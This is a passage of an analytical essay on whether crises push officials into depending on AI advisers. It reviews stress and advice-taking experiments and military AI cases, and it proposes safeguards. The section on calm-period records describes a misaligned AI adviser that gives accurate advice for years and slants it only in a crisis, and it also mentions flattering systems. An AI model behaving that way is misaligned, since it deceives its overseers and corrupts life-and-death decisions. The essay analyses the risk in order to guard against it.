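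A later experiment found no effect of stress. In *Social learning under acute stress* (2018), Cingl had 140 people, mostly students, judge which of two bags a computer had chosen. They first saw coloured marbles drawn from the bag, then saw which bag other participants thought more likely, and moved a slider to show how sure they were. Partway through the session, half of them gave a mock job interview and repeatedly subtracted 17 from 4,578 in front of observers in white coats, who showed no reaction. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose well above that of a group that did easier tasks without being judged.

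Stress barely changed how much more people responded to other participants' choices than to the marbles. The estimated change was −0.015 points on the probability scale (standard error 0.945), so a change of more than about two points is unlikely.

Driskell and Salas did give some evidence that their students were under stress, contrary to Cingl's objection. The students who expected gas reported feeling more panicky and excited in a questionnaire, though nobody measured their cortisol or heart rate.

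### A night without sleep

Long crises also deprive officials of sleep. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues had 46 students stay awake all night without caffeine, while 50 others slept normally. The next morning, each student estimated 30 airline distances between European cities and could revise each estimate after seeing advice. There was no time limit.

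The advice supposedly came from two earlier participants, one ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The first adviser's answers were off by an average of 16% and the second's by 55%. The students knew both ranks and saw which adviser had given each piece of advice.

Overall, the tired students gave the advice a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the rested students (p = 0.002). The table shows the weights for each adviser.

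| Adviser | Rested students | Tired students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 (p = 0.12) |
| Ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |

The tired students still gave the better adviser much more weight, but the gap in weight between the two advisers was smaller, at 0.19 compared with 0.25 for the rested students (p = 0.01). The researchers told the students which adviser was better, so the experiment does not show whether tired people can work that out for themselves.

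Relying more on advice may have been a sensible response to tiredness. The tired students' first estimates were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for the rested students, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Based on these average errors, the formula for the best weight suggests that the tired students should have given the weaker adviser a weight of about 0.47 and the better one about 0.91. By this rough standard, even the tired students used both advisers too little, although the errors may not meet the formula's assumptions.

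With the better adviser, the tired students caught up with the rested ones, and both groups' final estimates were off by about 23%. Both groups would have done better to adopt that adviser's answers outright. With the weaker adviser, the tired students reduced their error by 5 percentage points and the rested students by 8, even though the tired students gave the advice more weight. The difference in error reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

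This may be partly because Häusser and colleagues, like Rosbach and colleagues in their study of pathologists, ignored the direction of each change when they calculated the weight. More erratic revisions by the tired students would therefore have raised the measured weight without any gain in accuracy.

### Anxiety and the missing data

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on whether anxious people seek and use more advice. In the first, 102 students guessed three people's weight from photographs, then watched a film clip about either a climbing accident or tropical fish. Before guessing again, 90% of those who had seen the accident clip asked for advice, compared with 72% of the others. Among the students who asked, the anxious ones gave the advice a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.39.

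In the second experiment, students who watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly became angry and used advice less than students in a neutral mood. If this is right, an official's response to an attack could depend on whether it causes fear or anger. Later experiments suggested that anxious people were worse at telling good advice from bad and at allowing for an adviser's conflict of interest.

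The proposed explanation is that anxiety lowers people's confidence in their own judgment. In the dissertation's account of the third experiment, Brooks writes that the anxious students were less confident, but the averages she gives show the opposite, with 3.62 for the anxious students and 3.00 for the others on a scale where higher numbers mean more confidence. The two figures may have been swapped.

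The results are hard to check because both co-authors state on the Many Co-Authors site that they lack the data to reproduce any of the eight experiments. They say Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of them, but they don't know about the other three. They have posted no comment on the paper and no replication. The site's organizers have not vetted these answers, but until someone repeats the experiments, the paper is weak evidence that anxiety makes people use more advice.

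Cingl's experiment partly tests the same idea, since the mock interview made people more nervous and was unrelated to the task that followed. Its null result is evidence against a large general effect of anxiety. But Cingl's participants had clear evidence of their own from the marbles, whereas people guessing a stranger's weight have little.

### Groups whose members know different things

An official usually has several advisers, and each may know something the others don't. Kelly and Karau studied such groups in a 1999 experiment, which Bowman (2002) describes in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*. Groups of three decided which of two cholesterol drugs a company should sell. The full set of facts favoured one drug, but in some groups each member saw only some of the facts, so the worse drug looked better at first. These groups could find the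 right answer only by sharing what they knew.

Kelly and Karau asked groups to choose between two drugs, telling some to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as long as they needed. Time pressure helped groups whose members already preferred the better drug and harmed groups whose members slightly preferred the worse one. Contrary to Kelly and Karau's expectations, groups whose members strongly preferred the worse drug tended to do better under time pressure, but this result was not statistically significant.

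Bowman points out that even the hurried groups reported little time pressure. The groups also had to imagine reporting their decision to the company's president, which may have made them more careful. In his own experiment with the same kind of task, groups under less time pressure chose the better drug more often. *Group interaction and group decision-making*, a dissertation that Kelly supervised, found that time pressure led to worse decisions only when members strongly agreed at the start. So the surprising benefit of haste for groups that began with a strong wrong opinion was probably a fluke or an effect of the instructions.

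Groups in Bowman's experiment also did better when their information sheets marked which facts only one member had than when they kept unmarked sheets or discussed the facts from memory. An official's staff could similarly mark which parts of an AI system's assessment came from sources nobody else had seen.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in whether the threat was still present. Driskell and Salas's students were waiting for the gas as they answered, while Cingl's participants had already finished the interview. Good answers could not remove the source of stress in either case. An aircrew in an emergency, by contrast, can end the danger by doing its job well, and Driskell and Salas note that people may respond differently to that kind of stress. Officials are often in the aircrew's position, which could make them search harder for good advice or hold more tightly to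 a plan they believe will work.

People's reasons to doubt themselves also differed. The Navy students had almost nothing to base an answer on, and the sleepless students probably knew they were not at their best. Cingl's participants had seen the marbles and could reason from them. Stress may therefore make people more open to advice mainly when they have little confidence in their own answer, though no single experiment here tested this by varying both stress and confidence.

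The number of advisers may matter even more. A Navy student had only one partner to consult, but a president can choose among hundreds. Driskell and Salas suggest that the leader of a large organisation might centralise authority and rely more on a few trusted subordinates, even if leaders of small groups become more open to everyone. Janis's theory of groupthink, which George discusses, gives one reason. Members of a close-knit group under stress may seek agreement to protect their confidence, and so stop examining their plans critically.

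Both accounts could then be partly right. A president might listen more closely to three aides and less to everyone else. Whether an AI system gained or lost influence would depend largely on those aides. If they trusted the system, they would pass its assessment to the president with their support, but if only a distant agency used it, the president might never see the assessment.

### How far a laboratory resembles a national emergency

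None of these experiments used an AI adviser, and their participants were mostly students answering simple questions. George quotes a warning he and Holsti gave in 1975 about applying such research to policymakers. Few laboratory studies involve the complicated intellectual work that officials do, and many isolate people from the groups and organisations that would normally support or restrain them. Senior officials have also usually learned to cope with difficult decisions, so a mock interview that unsettles a student might hardly affect a minister.

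Real crises, however, can be far more stressful than any experiment, and they last longer. Theodore Sorensen, who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later wrote that fatigue had numbed the good sense of normally articulate men. Missing one night of sleep before a geography quiz is a mild version of that experience.

Stress can also change the organisation around a leader. George reports that government departments often search more widely for information in a crisis, unless they have too little time. A leader could therefore receive more advice but pay attention to less of it. The professionals in Whyte's simulations likewise asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but asking for it does not show that they would use it.

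Experiments that study one kind of strain at a time may also miss the effects of several together. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes a study of 42 people in which stress had little or no effect on decision quality until the researchers added time pressure. The study did not measure the use of advice, but it suggests that Cingl might have found a larger effect if participants had also been in a hurry.

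Averages may be especially misleading about severe stress. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, recalled that the pressure in 1962 brought out unexpected strengths in some people and overwhelmed others. A high official later told George that two important members of the president's advisory group had become so passive that colleagues took over their duties. Laboratory results are a poor guide to how people in that state would treat an AI system's advice, because researchers would have to stop an experiment long before a participant reached it.

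## How a crisis could turn discounting into dependence

The argument that a crisis could make officials depend on AI has five premises. Officials normally give AI advice less weight than it deserves. A crisis makes their judgments harder and leaves less time for them. People use advice more when a judgment is hard or rushed, especially if they have not yet formed a view. The AI system answers before the deadline but human staff may not, so the official may hear no other adviser. Haste also removes the checks that would expose a mistaken or slanted recommendation.

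### How far the weight has to rise

Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 40%, an AI system puts it at 80%, and the official will order a military response only if their own estimate rises above 60%. The last column of the table shows how high the system's estimate must be for the official to order a response.

| Weight of advice | Official's final estimate | Response | System estimate needed for a response |
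|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 52% | No | None is high enough |
| 0.60 | 64% | Yes | Above about 73% |
| 1 (adoption) | 80% | Yes | Above 60% |

The decision changes when the weight passes a tipping point:

tipping weight = (threshold − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight here is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.50. At a weight of 0.30, even a system estimate of 100% would bring the official only to 58%. The usual discount therefore keeps this official from acting on any of the system's warnings, whether true or false.

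The argument holds only if the weight on advice rises a lot or the official was already close to acting. The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 among the pathologists under time pressure would move this official's estimate from 59.6% to 62%, enough to produce a response. An equal rise from 0.30 would bring it only to 54.4%, which is too low.

### Officials give AI advice too little weight

The experiments with security professionals and cadets give this premise some support, as does newer research. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. They were reluctant to follow it, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were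 more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers.

Whether people who prefer human officers trust the machine too little depends on how accurate the machine is, and nobody has a long record of AI predictions about real attacks to judge that by.

The discount may also fade before any crisis begins. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes DASH 3, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which American, Canadian and British operators tested AI planning tools. Many were sceptical at first but came to trust the tools as they used them. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force and quotes only one former sceptic, so the evidence is weak. But if ordinary use builds trust, officials could come to depend on AI without a crisis.

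### A crisis makes the judgment harder and the time shorter

Officials have little time in a crisis, but they can sometimes get more. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow things down until tempers cool. An official who feels obliged to answer within ten minutes may in fact have a day to do so.

AI can itself shorten the time people have to decide. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that during the war with Iran, the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine data and identify targets, gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A large number of recommendations also leaves less time for each, even if none is urgent. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. One person reviewing those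 50 over an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

### Difficulty and haste raise the weight

The experiments on difficulty support this premise better than those on time pressure, which often found little or no increase in advice-taking. People who already had an answer tended to keep it when they had to revise in a hurry. Senior officials will often already have an answer too. For example, someone who has negotiated with a neighbouring government for years will have an opinion of its leader before the first satellite image arrives.

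That opinion may not cover everything the official has to decide. An official can be sure an attack is coming and still have no idea which of six responses is best. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that these systems structure the decision before a human gets involved, for instance by ranking targets and courses of action. An official who chooses carefully from the system's list may never consider options it left out.

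### The AI system is the only adviser to answer in time

In DASH-2, an earlier experiment in the same Air Force series, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley reports that in DASH 3 the tools took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans.

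This difference in speed can change a decision even if the official is no more open to advice than before. Suppose the official in the example always gives advice a total weight of 0.60. If the AI system estimates 80%, the staff estimate 50% and the official divides the 0.60 equally between them, the final estimate is 55%. If the staff miss the deadline and the official gives the whole 0.60 to the system, the final estimate is 64%, which is enough for a response.

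But human staff might also have advice to offer. At the average pace in DASH-2, they would have one or two plans ready after ten minutes and all three after 16. The AI system would be the sole adviser only if the deadline fell before the first human answer. That answer could take much longer if the question were about an adversary's intentions, because staff may need days to collect evidence, although the system might lack that evidence too.

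The premise becomes stronger if governments use AI to replace staff rather than supplement them. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army that no longer employs the other people has no slower human answer to wait for. Officials might also bypass the staff who remain. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes a commander or ambassador who consults an AI system directly in the 30 minutes before a meeting. An expert on the country might never learn of the question.

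### Haste removes the checks

Early in the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab, killing 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may have carried the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer chances to verify it, rather than created it.

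The case is good evidence that haste can make a check ineffective, but weak evidence about reliance on AI advice. People chose to ignore the warnings, and a commander could have done the same with a list drawn up entirely by hand. An automatic check also takes almost no time, so it can be kept even when the deadline is short.

Some errors are harder to check for automatically. The general who described DASH-2 to reporters said the faulty AI plans contained subtle mistakes, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. Finding such a mistake takes expertise and probably time.

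The conclusion does not need all five premises. Officials who already trust AI in calm periods could depend on it in a crisis without any shift, and the staff example works without a rise in the total weight of advice. But if checks still worked under pressure, someone would usually catch a bad recommendation before it did harm.

### How a slant changes the best weight

Suppose the system's estimates are consistently too high, by an average amount b. With J as the spread of the official's errors and A as the spread of the system's errors around that average, the best weight becomes:

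w = J² / (J² + A² + b²)

With the error sizes from the military-column example (J = 20 and A = 10), a slant of 20 lowers the best weight from 0.80 to 0.44 (400/900). The table shows the typical error of the final estimate with and without the slant.

| Weight of advice | No slant | Slant of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.30 | 14.3 | 15.5 |
| 0.44 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.60 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
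| 0.80 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 22.4 |

A crisis that doubled the weight an official gives the system's advice, from 0.30 to 0.60, would greatly improve the official's judgment if the system had no slant, but would barely change it if the system were slanted. Adopting the slanted answer outright is dangerous, because the official would then do worse than by ignoring it.

These figures assume that the official cannot correct for the slant. Someone who knew that the system always added 20 points could subtract them and go back to a weight of 0.80. An official who only suspects a slant can't simply subtract it. If the chance of a 20-point slant is 10%, the average value of b² is 40, and the best weight falls only to 0.74. That weight is reasonable if the slant is equally likely on any day, but far too large if the slant appears only when the stakes are high.

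### Why a good record in calm periods may not help

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several forms of misalignment that researchers have observed in experiments, including models that behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a particular condition occurs. Such a system would gain more than most from a crisis that made officials depend on it.

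A slant in the advice moves the official's estimate by the size of the slant multiplied by the weight the official gives the advice. A slant of 20 points moves the estimate by 6 points at a weight of 0.30, and by all 20 if the official adopts the answer. In calm periods the official also has time to compare the answer with other evidence, and the system could permanently lose its influence if the slant were discovered. A system that could anticipate this would do best to give accurate advice for years and slant it only in the crisis.

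The AI adviser's accurate answers would also earn trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of overreliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A record of accurate advice in calm periods also wouldn't show whether the system will slant its advice in a crisis. Suppose officials initially put the chance of that at 5%. If a sound system and a slanted one would both have given the same thousand accurate answers, the chance is still 5% after those answers. They are good evidence that the system isn't careless every day, but not that it will behave the same way in a crisis.

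The same problem can arise without any hidden aim. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that is rewarded for following military doctrine and might then fail against an enemy using irregular tactics. The system's errors might vary in direction, though, whereas a misaligned system's errors would favour its own aim.

Simulations suggest which way an AI adviser's advice could slant. In a study led by Kenneth Payne, three AI models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crises, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The models were playing a war game rather than advising an official, and newer ones may behave differently. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier 14-day simulation in which models varied a good deal. The one that escalated most was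 the only one not trained with human feedback. A government would therefore have to test the particular system it uses.

A misaligned system might also be unable to carry out such a plan, because it would have to recognise a real crisis and its developers might replace it before one came. If the system is sound, the shift towards greater reliance is welcome.

### Other ways officials could respond

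Dependence is only one possible response to a crisis. Officials may instead become rigid and ignore advice, or hesitate and keep asking for information until the deadline passes. They may also use advice selectively, as the Dutch police officers did, and accept only what confirms their plan.

The table shows the final estimate of an official who starts at 40% and has already prepared a military response, first if the system estimates 80% and then if it estimates 20%.

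| Response to advice | System estimates 80% | System estimates 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Usual discount (weight 0.30) | 52% | 34% |
| Dependence | 80% | 20% |
| Rigidity | 40% | 40% |
| Selective use | 80% | 40% |

The dependent official and the selective official both order a response when the system estimates 80%. Their behavior differs only when the system advises against the plan. The difference matters for the remedy, because the selective official already has a view and may need help to take contrary advice seriously. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe another failure, in which a system flatters its users. Such a system would make the two officials even harder to tell apart, because it would seldom disagree with them.

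The most likely response may depend on the person. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. If so, the average response across many officials would be a poor guide to what one president would do.

### How institutions could change the outcome

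Officials rarely use an AI system alone, and the people around them can weaken or strengthen its influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, asked technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered an AI assistant that could suggest military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with advice from the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice" and slowed the decision.

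This is a serious objection to the idea that AI would take over because it is fast. But the assistant was hypothetical and new to the experts, so they had good reason to question it. A council that had used the same system every morning for two years might skip those questions, particularly if it had only an hour to decide.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe how group dynamics could make dependence worse. An AI system could counter groupthink by challenging a favoured plan or suggesting neglected options. But if members have great confidence in it, they may all converge on its view, and a short deadline would add to the pressure to agree. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst who doubted the system might keep quiet.

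Agreement within the group could also be misleading. Suppose a general, an intelligence chief and a diplomat each consult the same AI system before the meeting and each report an 80% chance of attack. The official would hear three advisers agree, when all three were repeating the same system's estimate. Even an official who distrusted AI might be persuaded, because the advice would come from people the official trusted.

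The department that builds the system may also gain influence. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to develop the most capable systems, and a system's recommendations are likely to reflect its developers' assumptions. In the United States, that could give the Defense Department a larger say and create an unintended slant towards military options.

An adversary's use of AI also makes its actions harder to interpret. In the Taiwan exercise, the experts struggled to interpret Chinese moves once they had to consider that a machine might be choosing them. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that officials may treat a malfunction as a deliberate act. They cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing by an AI-enabled weapon than for one involving only a human operator.

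Two advisory systems could reinforce each other's mistakes. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) describes a loop in which one country raises its alert level on an AI warning, the other country's system classifies this as preparation for an attack, and that country's response appears to confirm the original warning. Officials in the first country would see their system's prediction come true without learning that it had helped cause the response.

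### Safeguards and what they cost

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The person who approves also needs a way to notice a bad recommendation.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The Cipher Brief puts the American air campaign against Iran at roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At half an hour per target, one stage of review would take about 170 hours a day, or just over 20 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military can provide that many reviewers, but adding reviewers would not make a half-hour review fast enough for a target that will move in five minutes.

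Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice. In the Israeli research, more detailed information removed the gap in approval between the AI system and human officers. That helps if the AI's advice is good, but a slanted system could also supply persuasive details.

Officials who write down their own estimate before seeing the system's advice have something to check the advice against, and auditors can later see how far the advice moved the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* groups measures that make people consider the evidence themselves, such as "cognitive forcing", separately from those that explain the system. Judging first takes time and may lead the official to reject a true warning. A government could reduce the delay by having a small team update its own estimate every day, so that one exists when the crisis begins. This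 protects against the system only if the system has not already selected the team's evidence.

Consulting a second, independent adviser reduces the effect of a slant in the first. Suppose two advisers each have an error spread of 10, their errors are independent, and one has a slant of 20. If the official averages their advice and gives that average the best weight against his or her own estimate, the typical error falls from 14.9 with the slanted adviser alone to 10.4. If both advisers share the slant, the error falls only to 14.6. A second copy of the same model, or a different model fed the same reports, may therefore add little.

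Disagreement between the advisers is also a weaker sign that something is wrong than it seems. With normally distributed errors, two sound advisers of this accuracy would differ by at least 20 points about one time in six. The official would need time to find out why they differed, and a human team would need time to produce its answer. The second adviser must also work without seeing the first adviser's answer, which means keeping some staff away from the system they would normally use.

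The official can test whether a deadline is real by asking what will become impossible if the decision waits an hour, and who says so. If nothing will, the staff can finish their work, and the conditions that favour dependence disappear. Someone other than the AI system should answer, because a slanted system could gain influence by announcing a false deadline. This is probably the easiest safeguard to use when there is time to spare. But if missiles are already in flight, the question takes minutes the official needs, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that slow decisions could leave the initiative to an adversary.

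*Rehearsing with faulty advice.* Exercises in which the system is sometimes wrong can teach officials to recognise its mistakes and show their organisation how often they accept bad advice. These exercises also break up the long runs of accurate advice that seem to encourage overreliance. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that experience with these systems before a crisis could determine whether their effects are good or bad.

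The mistakes in the exercises have to be realistic. Officials who practise on absurd recommendations will not learn to notice a plan with the wrong sensor for the weather. Someone who trains with advice that is wrong half the time may also reject too much advice from a system that is wrong one time in 20, so exercises should include correct advice that contradicts the official's plan. Rehearsal tests the officials better than it tests the system, because a system could give sound advice in every exercise and still give bad advice in a real crisis.
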